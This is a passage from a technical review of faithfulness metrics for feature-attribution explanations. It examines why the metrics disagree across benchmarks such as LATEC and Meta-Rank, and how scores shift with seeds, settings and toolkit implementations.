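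The two views lead to different advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree. This makes sense if the metrics are imperfect indicators of faithfulness, because agreement between them would then be evidence of it. Shanklin and colleagues ask people to report one specification and justify it for the intended use. If they are right, five conflicting scores don't help an applicant who wants to know which reason to act on.

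### Why low correlations do not settle the matter

Published correlations between faithfulness metrics are often low, both in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment and in larger benchmarks. Gevaert and colleagues interpreted the low correlations they found as a sign that the metrics measure different underlying concepts. But random error also lowers correlations, even between two measures of the same thing.

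Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, use the standard definition of reliability from measurement theory. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

$$r_X = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Suppose two metrics X and Y have reliabilities $r_X$ and $r_Y$, and their errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The errors then add to the variance of each metric but not to the covariance between them. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores, the observed correlation is

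$$r_{XY} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}$$

Dividing the observed correlation between two metrics by the square root of the product of their reliabilities recovers the underlying correlation, ρ. This step is called the correction for attenuation. If two metrics each have a reliability of 0.3 and their observed correlation is 0.2, the implied underlying correlation is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

The corrected correlation depends heavily on the metrics' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.2, the corrected correlation is 1 when both reliabilities are 0.2, but 0.4 when both are 0.5. Metrics that share a fill-in value may also share errors, which raises the observed correlation and makes the corrected one too high.

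The kind of reliability to use in the formula also depends on what is being compared. Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a metric ranks explanation methods from image to image, so it suits a comparison of two metrics' general rankings of methods, where some of the variation between images counts as noise. Comparing two metrics' scores for the same heatmaps requires knowing how much each score changes when the metric is rerun on the same heatmap. A metric with a fixed fill-in and no random sampling gives the same score every time, so its reliability is 1 and the formula makes no correction for it, even if its scores are wrong.

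If metrics were reliable individually but disagreed with one another, the disagreement would be harder to blame on noise. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations of a model's uncertainty. Most of its eight metrics ranked the explanation methods consistently across samples, but "inter-method agreement" stayed low. Tomsett and colleagues use that term for agreement between explanation methods about which inputs score well. If the paper uses it the same way, the result doesn't concern disagreement between metrics.

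### A study that could separate the views

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking whether different tests measure the same trait by measuring several traits, each with several methods, and correlating all the scores. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across methods, which is called convergent validity. Scores for different traits should correlate less, even when they come from the same method, which is called discriminant validity. If questionnaires about anxiety and sociability correlate more strongly than a questionnaire and an interview about anxiety, the test format is probably influencing the scores.

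For faithfulness metrics, Shanklin and colleagues' metric families can serve as the traits and the fill-in values as the methods. A tester would score, say, 30 explanations of one output with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using both the average colour and a neighbour average as the fill-in. All the scores must concern the same output, because differences in difficulty between images could otherwise create a correlation. Each view predicts a different pattern of correlations after correction for attenuation.

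| Pair of measurements | One construct | Different questions | Effects of the fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, different fill-in | High | High | Low |
| Different family, same fill-in | High | Low | High |
| Different family, different fill-in | High | Low | Low |

Anyone testing how metrics correlate should include measures unrelated to faithfulness, such as the compressed file size of the heatmap. If file size correlated with comprehensiveness as strongly as sufficiency did, a high correlation between the two metrics would be weak evidence that both measure faithfulness.

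The study would also need both purely additive networks and networks with redundant features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency always agree on a purely additive network, so the first pattern would appear there even if the two metrics test different statements. Redundant features make the second pattern more likely. The answer to whether faithfulness is one construct might therefore differ between the two kinds of network. Tomsett and colleagues' correlations cover a few of these pairs for one small network, without the correction.

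Li and colleagues ran a study of convergent and discriminant validity on a different kind of explanation. Their explanations describe concepts inside a language model, such as "terminologies related to computer networks". A concept corresponds to a direction v in the model's internal representation h of a token, and the tester removes the concept by subtracting that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

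If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The concept's faithfulness is the resulting change in the model's output.

Seven faithfulness measures came from combining this removal, or a tiny push along v, with several ways to measure the output change. Li and colleagues compared them with measures of readability, or how easily people can understand a concept. They first checked reliability, citing a usual minimum of 0.9 when the same measurement is repeated. One faithfulness measure and three readability measures failed the reliability checks. Li and colleagues report that the validity tests supported the rest.

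This is the right kind of evidence, but the test was fairly easy to pass. All six surviving faithfulness measures disturb the same internal representation, and four of them use the same removal step. Two others differ only in whether they track the model's predicted token or the correct one, so they return the same number whenever the model is right. A low correlation between readability and faithfulness also isn't surprising, because they are such different properties. A harder test would check whether measures of dependence and retained support agree with each other across different ways of removing a concept.

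## How much the metrics disagree in large comparisons

The views described so far predict different patterns of disagreement. If the metrics are noisy, the disagreement should be irregular and should shrink as testers average over more images. If flawed test procedures cause it, it should shrink when the procedures improve. If the metrics answer different questions, the same metrics should keep disagreeing in the same way on every network and dataset. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network, which isn't enough to distinguish these patterns, but several teams have since tested many combinations of explanation methods, metrics, networks and datasets.

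Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran the largest of these comparisons, a benchmark called LATEC. They had reviewed 18 earlier studies of explanations for images and found contradictory conclusions about some methods. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared metrics on tabular data rather than images. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* introduced a benchmark called Meta-Rank, which varies the network and the dataset but uses only one kind of metric.

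| Comparison | Explanation methods | Faithfulness metrics | Networks and datasets | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | 14 | 12 | 8 image datasets, one network each | Spearman correlation between metrics, Krippendorff's alpha across images |
| Barr and colleagues | 3, each with 4 reference inputs, plus random scores | 3 | 5 tabular datasets, a linear and a three-layer network for each | Rank correlations |
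| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 11 | 9 datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds, three networks each | Spread of a method's ranks across metrics, correlation between metrics |
| Meta-Rank | 8 | 1, in both removal orders | 4 image datasets and 6 networks, in 13 pairings | Spearman correlation between rankings |

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, used the same faithfulness metrics for images and text, so that explanation methods could be compared across both. They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on ImageNet, and language transformers on the sentiment of film reviews. Klein and colleagues object that the chosen metrics mostly work in similar ways and so tend to rank methods alike, which makes agreement among them weak evidence.

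### How widely the ranks scatter

LATEC ranks each explanation method with 11 faithfulness metrics, and Klein and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of a method's 11 ranks. They found that this standard deviation was similar across networks and datasets within each kind of data, and concluded that no single choice of network or dataset causes the disagreement.

They don't give the average deviation expected if the metrics ranked methods at random, but it is easy to work out. A random rank among n methods has a variance of (n² − 1)/12. With 11 metrics, the measured standard deviation would average about 0.94 times the square root of that variance.

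| Network | Methods ranked | Observed standard deviation | Expected from random ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, volumes | 14 | 3.07 | 3.8 |
| 3D EfficientNet, volumes | 14 | 3.41 | 3.8 |
| Simple3DFormer, volumes | 17 | 3.61 | 4.6 |
| PointNet, point clouds | 11 | 2.90 | 3.0 |
| DGCNN, point clouds | 11 | 2.97 | 3.0 |
| PC Transformer, point clouds | 14 | 3.55 | 3.8 |

On point clouds (objects stored as sets of 3D points), the metrics agree hardly more than random rankings would. They agree somewhat more on volumes, but the ranks still vary widely.

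Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks for images varied significantly less than random ones. When they combined the results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, the ranks passed in a large majority of cases for three methods, including DeepSHAP, but in only about 27 per cent for four others, including occlusion and DeepLIFT. Occlusion never passed on faithfulness alone. But 11 ranks are too few to detect modest agreement, so failing this test doesn't show that the metrics ranked a method at random.

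Some of the scatter comes from a metric that could not have worked on one dataset. LATEC's "sufficiency", which is unrelated to DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name, checks whether images with similar heatmaps get the same predicted class. With 50 images drawn from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an image would share its class with about 0.05 others on average, so there are almost no same-class pairs to compare. Klein and colleagues point out this problem but keep the metric in their ranking.

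### Which metrics agree

Klein and colleagues then looked at which pairs of metrics ranked the image methods similarly. Pixel-flipping, insertion and deletion, which remove or restore pixels step by step, tended to agree with one another, and also with faithfulness correlation and the closely related faithfulness estimate.

ROAD and monotonicity correlation were designed to correct faults in these two groups, but their rankings correlated negatively with those of the metrics they were meant to improve. ROAD disguises the deleted pixels, and monotonicity correlation relates importance scores to the uncertainty in the network's probability estimates.

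This could mean that the agreeing metrics share an error that ROAD removes. It could also mean that ROAD adds its own error, and Klein and colleagues warn that its noise setting needs careful tuning. Counting the metrics on each side doesn't show which explanation is right.

Klein and colleagues' combined ranking of the image methods, which pools three datasets and three networks, only partly fits the pattern. As expected, pixel-flipping has a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with insertion and only 0.1 with ROAD. But the faithfulness estimate correlates at about 0.4 with pixel-flipping and 0.55 with ROAD. The step-by-step metrics do form a family, but their link to the correlation metrics is weaker than the summary suggests.

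*DocXEval*, which pooled rankings over all its datasets, models and settings, found broader agreement among metrics on models that read documents. Comprehensiveness-style AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate and the area between the two removal curves all correlated strongly. Shanklin and colleagues put the first three in different families, so on their view we would expect more disagreement. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest, and they also failed to separate the explanation methods statistically. This favours the view that the metrics are meant to measure the same property and that some measure it poorly.

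Two recent studies of language models support the idea that different kinds of metric disagree more than similar ones. Both evaluate the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three correlational scores with a causal one, which records how an intervention changes the answer's probability. Across five models and three question sets, all 45 average rank correlations were between 0.00 and 0.22. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three scores of the same kind had correlations of at least 0.67 with one another. Some of that agreement is expected, because two of the three are the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm.

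*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives the clearest support for the view that metrics measure different properties. It attributes a language model's output to features inside the model, and compares explanations for single inputs (local) with explanations for the model in general (global). Local explanations were better at predicting the direction of a feature's effect. They also seemed better at predicting its importance, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for how active the features were, and in one part of the model global explanations did better. The better choice therefore depends on which property someone needs. The evidence is limited because most of the associations tested were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

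### Why a majority vote can mislead

When metrics disagree, choosing the method that most of them favour works well if their errors are independent. Suppose five metrics each identify the more faithful of two explanations 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If three of the five are versions of one test and always agree, they determine the majority regardless of the other two, and it is right only 70 per cent of the time.

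The shared error can also be systematic. One example is how occlusion and gradient × input compare in Klein and colleagues' image rankings. Occlusion covers one block of pixels at a time and assigns importance to whole regions, while gradient × input scores single pixels. The table shows each method's rank among 17, where 1 is best.

| Metric | Occlusion | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
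| Pixel-flipping | 16 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Deletion | 15 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Insertion | 12 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| IROF (deletes whole segments) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| ROAD | 8 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 3 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 14 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Sufficiency (LATEC's version) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

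Gradient × input does better than occlusion on six of the eleven metrics. It wins on pixel-flipping, deletion and insertion but loses on region perturbation, IROF and the faithfulness estimate, so testers who used only the first three or only the last three would reach opposite conclusions. Without sufficiency, which can't work on ImageNet, the two methods tie at five metrics each.

Klein and colleagues attribute occlusion's ranks to its similarity to some of the metrics. Occlusion scores well on region perturbation, which also replaces blocks of the image. It scores worse on metrics that delete pixels in fine steps, because it gives every pixel in a block the same importance. Zhou and Shah's proofs about word omission showed a similar overlap between method and metric on text. Occlusion's ranks on faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate need a different explanation, because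 neither metric deletes image regions. They may arise because both metrics compare importance scores with drops in the output, and occlusion's scores are themselves such drops.

One of Barr and colleagues' three metrics, bottleneck distance, has the majority problem by design. It summarises the shape of each set of explanations as a small network and measures how far that network is from those of the other sets. The set closest to the rest gets the best score. Suppose three sets are poor and two are good, the distance between sets of the same quality is 1, and the distance between a poor set and a good one is 5. Each poor set has an average distance of (1 + 1 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3, and each good one has (1 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 4, so the poor sets score better. Barr and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the metric has no notion of "faithful" built in.

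Klein and colleagues recommend using a large, diverse set of metrics, and they report the spread of ranks alongside the average so that readers can see when the metrics disagree. Diversity is harder to ensure, since six of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore parts of the input in order of importance. Giving each family of similar metrics equal weight would stop the largest family from dominating, but someone would have to decide which metrics belong together, and Klein and colleagues' results don't make clear where the faithfulness estimate belongs.

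### Whether any method leads

No method came first under most metrics in LATEC. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point and say it is consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. The method averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. Its average faithfulness rank supports their claim on images, but on point clouds it came last of the 11 methods on the two convolutional networks. LIME had the worst average rank of any method on images and the best on point clouds.

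DeepSHAP was in the top six on nine of the 11 metrics for images, but it came first on only one. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last feature maps, both did well on ImageNet. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP under most metrics but did much worse on IROF and on the number of pixels that must be removed before the prediction changes. In LATEC's image ranking, Grad-CAM and two related methods ranked first to third on IROF, ahead of DeepSHAP. The same metric can therefore rank the same two methods differently in two studies. These two studies used different networks, and LATEC used more datasets.

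Barr and colleagues found that the reference input mattered more than the explanation method. They listed the top three explanations for each metric on each dataset, and 26 of the 45 places went to explanations that compare an input with members of the opposite class.

### Changing the network or the dataset

Meta-Rank trained or reused six convolutional networks and ranked eight explanation methods on 13 network-dataset pairs, in both removal orders. It counted a Spearman correlation above 0.8 as strong.

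| What changed | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is strict for eight methods. If one method drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.76, which Meta-Rank calls moderate. Only the last row directly measures disagreement between metrics, because even a perfect metric might rank the methods differently on another network or dataset.

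Meta-Rank also repeated four of its test cases with ROAD, and no pair of cases reached a strong correlation. Like ROAD's Food-101 results, this raises doubts about whether better procedures remove the disagreement.

The rankings are more than noise, however. When Meta-Rank ranked the methods at different points in the training of one network, the order under the same metric hardly changed between the 100th and 200th passes through the data, when the network itself changed little.

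Contrary to Meta-Rank's main finding, Klein and colleagues report that rankings "typically generalize well" across datasets and networks, apart from a few methods such as the Grad-CAM family. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Klein and colleagues compare a method's average rank over all the metrics for a criterion, while Meta-Rank compares rankings by a single metric. Average ranks are steadier, and a method's average can stay the same on every dataset while the individual metrics still disagree about its rank on each one.

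### Good against poor, and good against good

The large comparisons suggest that metrics agree better about clear differences than about small ones. If 11 independent metrics ranked 17 methods at random, each method's average rank would fall within about three places of 9 in 95 per cent of cases. In LATEC's image ranking, LIME's average is 14.7 and DeepSHAP's is 4.8, both outside that range. Gradient × input, at 7.1, and occlusion, at 9.3, are inside it. (Related metrics tend to err together, so extreme averages are somewhat more likely than this calculation implies.)

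Meta-Rank's leaderboard shows the same thing more directly. For two methods p and q, let P be the share of the 26 test cases in which p outranks q. Meta-Rank looks for a score κ for each method such that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

The eight scores approximate how often one method beats another, though they can't reproduce all 28 pairwise comparisons exactly. Gradient × input leads with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients follows with 2.07, which implies that Gradient × input wins about 56 per cent of their contests. Plain gradients beat guided backpropagation about 55 per cent of the time. Deconvolution, an early method, comes last with −3.97 and loses to Gradient × input almost every time. A leaderboard hides these differences because it shows a near-even contest and a near-certain win alike, as a difference in rank.

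Gevaert and colleagues compared every method with random scores. On the two datasets of small greyscale images, most methods beat the random scores significantly on nearly all metrics. On larger images the results depended more on the metric. Methods that produce coarse heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM, did well on different metrics from methods that produce fine-grained ones, such as DeepLIFT. Metrics that delete single pixels and metrics that delete segments agreed more on small images, where a segment is only a few pixels. So the size of the deleted region may explain much of the disagreement on large images, and averaging over more images would not remove that disagreement.

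Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus on faithfulness, but two of their metrics, PGI and the area under an ablation curve, had the same top three explanations in the same order on each of the five datasets. Bottleneck distance matched them in only four of those 15 places. All the disagreement about which explanations are best therefore came from bottleneck distance, which rewards resemblance. PGI and the ablation curve still differed further down the ranking.

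Their test on explanations with a known order of faithfulness is less reassuring. They took the correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so that each version was less faithful than the one before. Only the ablation curve's score got steadily worse. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations were in the wrong place, and PGI did not follow the order. PGI's failure can't be explained by its measuring a different property, since no sensible measure would rate a shuffled explanation as better. This suggests that PGI, at least with these settings, is unreliable.

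These findings don't show that the metrics disagree only about methods with similar scores. Occlusion ranks second on faithfulness correlation and 16th on pixel-flipping, a difference that noise between nearly tied methods would rarely produce. Its average rank is in the middle of the field, which hides the disagreement and makes occlusion look mediocre.

### What would settle the size of the problem

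None of these comparisons reports how often two metrics contradict each other when both show a clear difference. Correlations don't provide that number, because they combine reversals of near-ties with reversals of large differences.

LATEC's public files, with 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores, would allow a first estimate of the share of method pairs that two metrics clearly rank in opposite orders. For each network and dataset, a researcher could split the 50 images into two halves and use each metric to compare every pair of methods on each half. A metric's ranking would count as clear if the same method scored better on both halves by more than the metric's scores vary between images. If the share were 2 or 3 per cent, most published disagreement would concern methods that are about equally good, and choosing either would do little harm. If it were 20 per cent, averaging over more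 images would not help, and people would have to decide which metric to trust.

With only 50 images, many metrics might not show any reliable differences, so the estimate would probably require scoring more images. It should also separate pairs of metrics in the same family from pairs in different families, and pixel-level explanations from regional ones. If nearly all the confident reversals involved a difference in scale, as with occlusion, researchers could remove them by reducing every heatmap to the same blocks before scoring. If the reversals remained, it would be hard to avoid concluding that those pairs of metrics measure different things.

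## How scores change with seeds, data, settings and software

If pixel-flipping ranks two explanation methods one way with black squares and the opposite way with blurring, then any comparison between pixel-flipping and another metric partly reflects the choice of settings. Klein and colleagues chose metric settings separately for each dataset because some settings depend on properties of the data, so their benchmark can't isolate the effect of the settings. Smaller studies and a few calculations can measure that effect separately.

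### Training seeds

Two networks with the same design and training data still differ because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Studies of this effect mostly compare the explanations, not their faithfulness scores. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) retrained BERT from different starting weights and correlated the words' importance scores between the two versions. The importance scores changed only to a limited extent, though more for long sentences. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) acknowledges that heatmaps vary with the training seed, but found that its own summaries of importance by image region stayed stable on two networks.

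A retrained network may use different words, so a changed explanation can still be correct. For ranking methods, retraining matters if it moves the faithfulness scores by more than the gaps between methods. In Azzolin and colleagues' comparison of graph networks, the spread between training runs (one to three points out of 100) was about as large as those gaps.

The gaps between methods were even smaller in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which explains networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the stop that the gradient method ranked highest flipped the network's decision in about half of the steps. Averaged over six networks, this flip rate differed by no more than 0.02 between plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, even though they highlighted different kinds of feature. A seed effect of one to three points could change the methods' order.

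Some explanation methods have to be trained, so their scores can vary with the training seed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes one such method and reports its circuit score for three training seeds on 12 combinations of task and model. The average over all 12 varied little between seeds (mean 2.03, standard deviation 0.04). But on one set of exam questions, one seed scored 2.99 and the three-seed mean was 2.50, so the other two seeds must have averaged about 2.25. Running only the seed that scored 2.99 would have overstated the mean on those questions by about a fifth.

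The network also affects how much an explanation method's seed matters. *SAM* (2020) tested a method that searches for the important region of an image from a random starting mask. On classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to an image, different seeds produced more similar heatmaps. Deletion and insertion scores also varied less on these classifiers when the study changed the explanation methods' settings.

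### Random draws inside the metric

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation scores are estimated from a random sample of altered inputs. Captum and Quantus, two widely used software libraries, draw ten samples by default for infidelity.

Ten random deletions are few, even for the toy review. Shapley has better infidelity than leave-one-out when all seven possible deletions are equally likely. But if a tester scores both attributions on ten random draws from those seven, leave-one-out scores better about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 draws, this happens well under 1 per cent of the time.

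Fixing the random seed makes the score repeatable but no more accurate, because the tester gets the same ten samples and the same error every time. In repeated runs, Gevaert and colleagues found that this sampling error is larger on large images, where ten samples cover a tiny share of the possible deletions. Variation from sampling is the easiest kind to remove, because it only takes more computing.

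### Datasets and classes

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* scored three explanation methods by the area under the curve of the network's output as pixels are removed, where lower is better. With one standard group of settings, plain gradients ranked first on handwritten digits, clothing images and ImageNet, but last on chest X-rays. The networks also differed between datasets, so the data may not be the only cause.

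The same settings can make a test more severe on one dataset than on another. For example, replacing pixels with black removes information from a photograph, but it changes nothing in the background of a digit image if that background is already black.

The class can affect scores as much as the dataset does. Integrated Gradients ranked first on Baer and colleagues' weak waves and last on their strong waves, a difference that an average over both classes would hide.

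### Settings that look like details

The number of removal steps can change a score without changing anything about the explanations. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* reports these scores on the digits before and after a search for settings that favour plain gradients:

| Method | Standard settings | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 25.19 | 51.41 |
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 41.57 |
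| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 49.25 |

Every score roughly doubled, and the ratios between methods stayed almost the same. This is most likely because the search halved the number of pixels removed at each step, from 28 to 14. That doubles the number of steps for a 784-pixel image, which also doubles the area unless it is divided by the number of steps. If so, the search mostly changed the scale of the scores. Two papers that report deletion areas of 25 and 50 may have found the same result using different step sizes.

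Subset size is another such choice, as the toy review showed for faithfulness correlation. For this metric on ImageNet, Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* uses subsets of 224 features with a black fill-in. When Hedström and colleagues, who helped write the library, tuned the same metric, they chose 102 features and a mean fill-in. They did not try subsets of 224. Another tutorial, *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, encourages users to test how much the scores depend on such choices.

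Metrics can also track either the network's raw output for a class or the probability computed from the raw outputs of all classes. Suppose the raw outputs for an image are 10 for "frog" and 4 for "truck", which makes the probability of "frog" 0.998. Deleting patch X changes the outputs to 8 and 0. The raw output for "frog" falls by 2, but its probability rises slightly because the output for "truck" falls further. Deleting patch Y changes the outputs to 9 and 8, so the raw output for "frog" falls by 1 and its probability falls to 0.73. A metric that tracks raw outputs therefore ranks X above Y, and one that tracks probabilities ranks Y above X.

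Infidelity scores also depend on whether the software takes absolute values of the attributions. If a model adds three features with weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, those weights are a perfect attribution, and the infidelity for single deletions is 0. With absolute values, the attribution predicts that deleting the second feature lowers the output by 0.4, when it actually raises it by 0.4, so the infidelity becomes 0.8²/3, or about 0.21. In Quantus, the infidelity metric keeps the signs by default, but the example in its documentation turns on absolute values. Users who copy the example will therefore get different scores from those who rely on the defaults, for any method that gives negative importance.

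### Choosing settings to favour a method

*From Flexibility to Manipulation*, by Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, shows how easily someone could exploit these choices. They collected settings that are common in the literature: three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three fill-ins (two kinds of noise, and blurring) and the option to normalise the attribution. All 18 combinations would be easy to defend in a paper. On the digits, changing only the fill-in from uniform noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. Its score improved from 25.19 to 19.31, while the scores of the other two methods got worse.

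They then searched for the combination that most favours a chosen method over its rivals. The table shows which method scored best after each search.

| Dataset | Standard settings | Search favours LRP | Search favours gradients | Search favours KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gradients | LRP | Gradients | Gradients |
| Clothes | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients |
| Chest X-rays | LRP | LRP | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
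| ImageNet | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients |

A dishonest author could make any of the three methods score best on the chest X-rays, but the search never moved plain gradients out of first place on the clothing images or ImageNet, so the risk of such manipulation looks limited.

But the search probably missed some combinations that change the order of the methods. It maximised the difference between raw scores, which grows with the number of steps, so it may have selected combinations with long curves instead. The paper's other results support this. Plain gradients had the worst average rank of the three methods across all combinations on both clothes and ImageNet, so another method must have beaten them in some combinations.

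Wickstrøm and his co-authors also propose that average rank as the remedy. Their Mean Resilience Rank ranks the methods from 0 for the best under every combination, divides each rank by the number of methods, and averages the results, so an author can't pick one convenient combination. With three methods, a randomly ranked method would average 0.33. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31. None is far from chance, so when nobody can choose the settings, this metric does little to show which of the three is the most faithful.

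The paper acknowledges that this remedy has drawbacks. It multiplies the computing required, and the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and a bad choice could make manipulation easier. For example, adding two more kinds of noise would mean that noise counted four times and blurring only once. The paper suggests a shared database of benchmark results, which would at least make unusual choices visible.

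### Five versions of infidelity

Software adds choices that users may not know they are making. For example, Yeh and colleagues gave an exact formula for infidelity, but it doesn't specify the perturbation, and toolkits that implement it define the perturbation differently.

| Toolkit | What it does to the input | Rescaling of the importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Captum's *Metrics* | Whatever function the user supplies; the documentation's example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 | Best-fitting factor, optional and off by default |
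| Quantus | Blackens square patches, of size 4 by default; images only | Division by the largest score, optional and off by default |
| attribench | Whatever perturbation generators the user supplies | Best-fitting factor, always on |
| InterpretDL | Slides a grey square over the image | |
| BEExAI | Adds noise of a chosen strength | |

The difference in perturbations alone would be enough to change rankings. Noise as weak as in Captum's example should favour plain gradients, but they may poorly predict the effect of black patches, which are a much larger change.

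The rescaling column hides a second difference. Captum has an option called "normalize" and Quantus has one called "normalise", and they do different things. Captum multiplies the attribution by the factor

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\,I^{\top}\phi\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I^{\top}\phi)^2\big]}$$

which is the factor that makes the squared error as small as possible. The metric then ignores the overall scale of the attribution and scores only its proportions. Quantus divides by the largest score in the attribution, without regard to the model's output.

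The table illustrates this with the toy review's infidelity over all seven deletions, where lower is better. The last row uses doubled Shapley values, as a method with an arbitrary scale might produce.

| Attribution | No rescaling | Best-fitting factor | Division by the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (0, 0, 0.3) | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.251 |
| Shapley (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.036 | 0.022 | 1.632 |
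| Shapley, doubled (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.394 | 0.022 | 1.632 |

Infidelity can rank the same attributions of the same model differently depending on how the tester rescales them. Shapley scores beat leave-one-out with no rescaling and with the best-fitting factor, but lose badly when the tester divides by the largest score. Doubled Shapley scores lose to leave-one-out with Captum's default and beat it with attribench's only option.

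Documentation can also mislead. According to the Quantus page, the normalising function applies "in case normalise=False", which is presumably a slip for "True". Captum includes a warning about a subtler problem, which is that some methods, such as the usual form of Integrated Gradients, already multiply by the size of the input. If a feature has a value of 2, a weight of 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 2. Deleting the feature is a perturbation of 2, and multiplying the perturbation by this score gives a predicted drop of 2 × 2 = 4, when the real drop is 2. Captum has a helper function that divides the perturbation by the distance to the baseline, but the user has to apply it.

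Bugs also change scores. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* lists a fix to how the library handled the arguments to its normalising function, so the same code may return different scores before and after an update.

This comparison can't include other toolkits because they use different metrics. OpenXAI, a benchmark for tabular data, relies on the prediction gaps PGI and PGU. Text metrics also change when adapted to other data. The time-series library tint offers comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but a reading can't be deleted from a time series the way a word can be deleted from text, so its versions take a baseline as an argument.

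### One name for several metrics, and several names for one

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) tried to collect every automatic metric for explanations. They found that keyword searches miss most metrics, because papers usually introduce them alongside a new explanation method and the field has no shared vocabulary. They searched databases mainly for surveys and then followed the citations, which led them to 317 of the 362 publications that proposed a metric or a new variant.

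Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the more than 400 metrics in these publications into 41 groups by method and purpose. Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, their term for faithfulness. One of these, "Guided Perturbation Fidelity", draws on 75 publications. Metrics in a group may differ only in their settings or in details of the dataset, so a group can contain versions that rank methods in opposite orders, as the noise and blurring versions did for LRP on the digits.

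Metrics with the same name can belong to different groups. The review has a small group called "Sufficiency", based on two publications, in a category of metrics that observe the model without altering its input. LATEC's sufficiency metric is of this kind, but DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency alters the input, so it doesn't belong there. A reader who finds that a method "scores well on sufficiency" has to check which metric the paper used.

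Similar metrics can also have different names. PnPXAI, a toolkit from the OpenXAI project (which is separate from the OpenXAI benchmark), includes a metric called MuFidelity. It correlates summed importance scores with changes in the prediction, as faithfulness correlation does. Bhatt and colleagues denoted faithfulness correlation by μ with a subscript F. PnPXAI's version also adds noise to the inputs before masking them, and draws 150 perturbations by default.

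It can even be unclear whether a higher or lower score is better. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* fills in its form for deletion AUC as an example. Deletion AUC is the area under the removal curve, and lower is better. But the example describes a method that unfairly gets a "high" score by making the model's confidence drop, which would give a small area. The form has no entry for which direction is better, and this example shows that it needs one.

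### What a reproducible score has to state

The existing templates cover part of the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, including the exact output under explanation, any change of sign or scale, the baseline, the number of samples, the seeds and the variance. For faithfulness, it asks only that authors report at least one metric. It recommends Quantus as a reference implementation, but "infidelity from Quantus" doesn't specify the patch size, fill-in or scaling. The evaluation card is meant for papers that introduce a metric, not for the many more that use one.

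To let someone else obtain the same score, a paper needs to give:

- the formula, whether high or low is better, and whether the authors divided by the number of steps;
- the model's training seed, and the spread over several seeds if the claim is about a type of model;
- the output they tracked (raw or probability) and the class they tracked it for;
- whether the importance scores kept their signs, and how the authors rescaled them;
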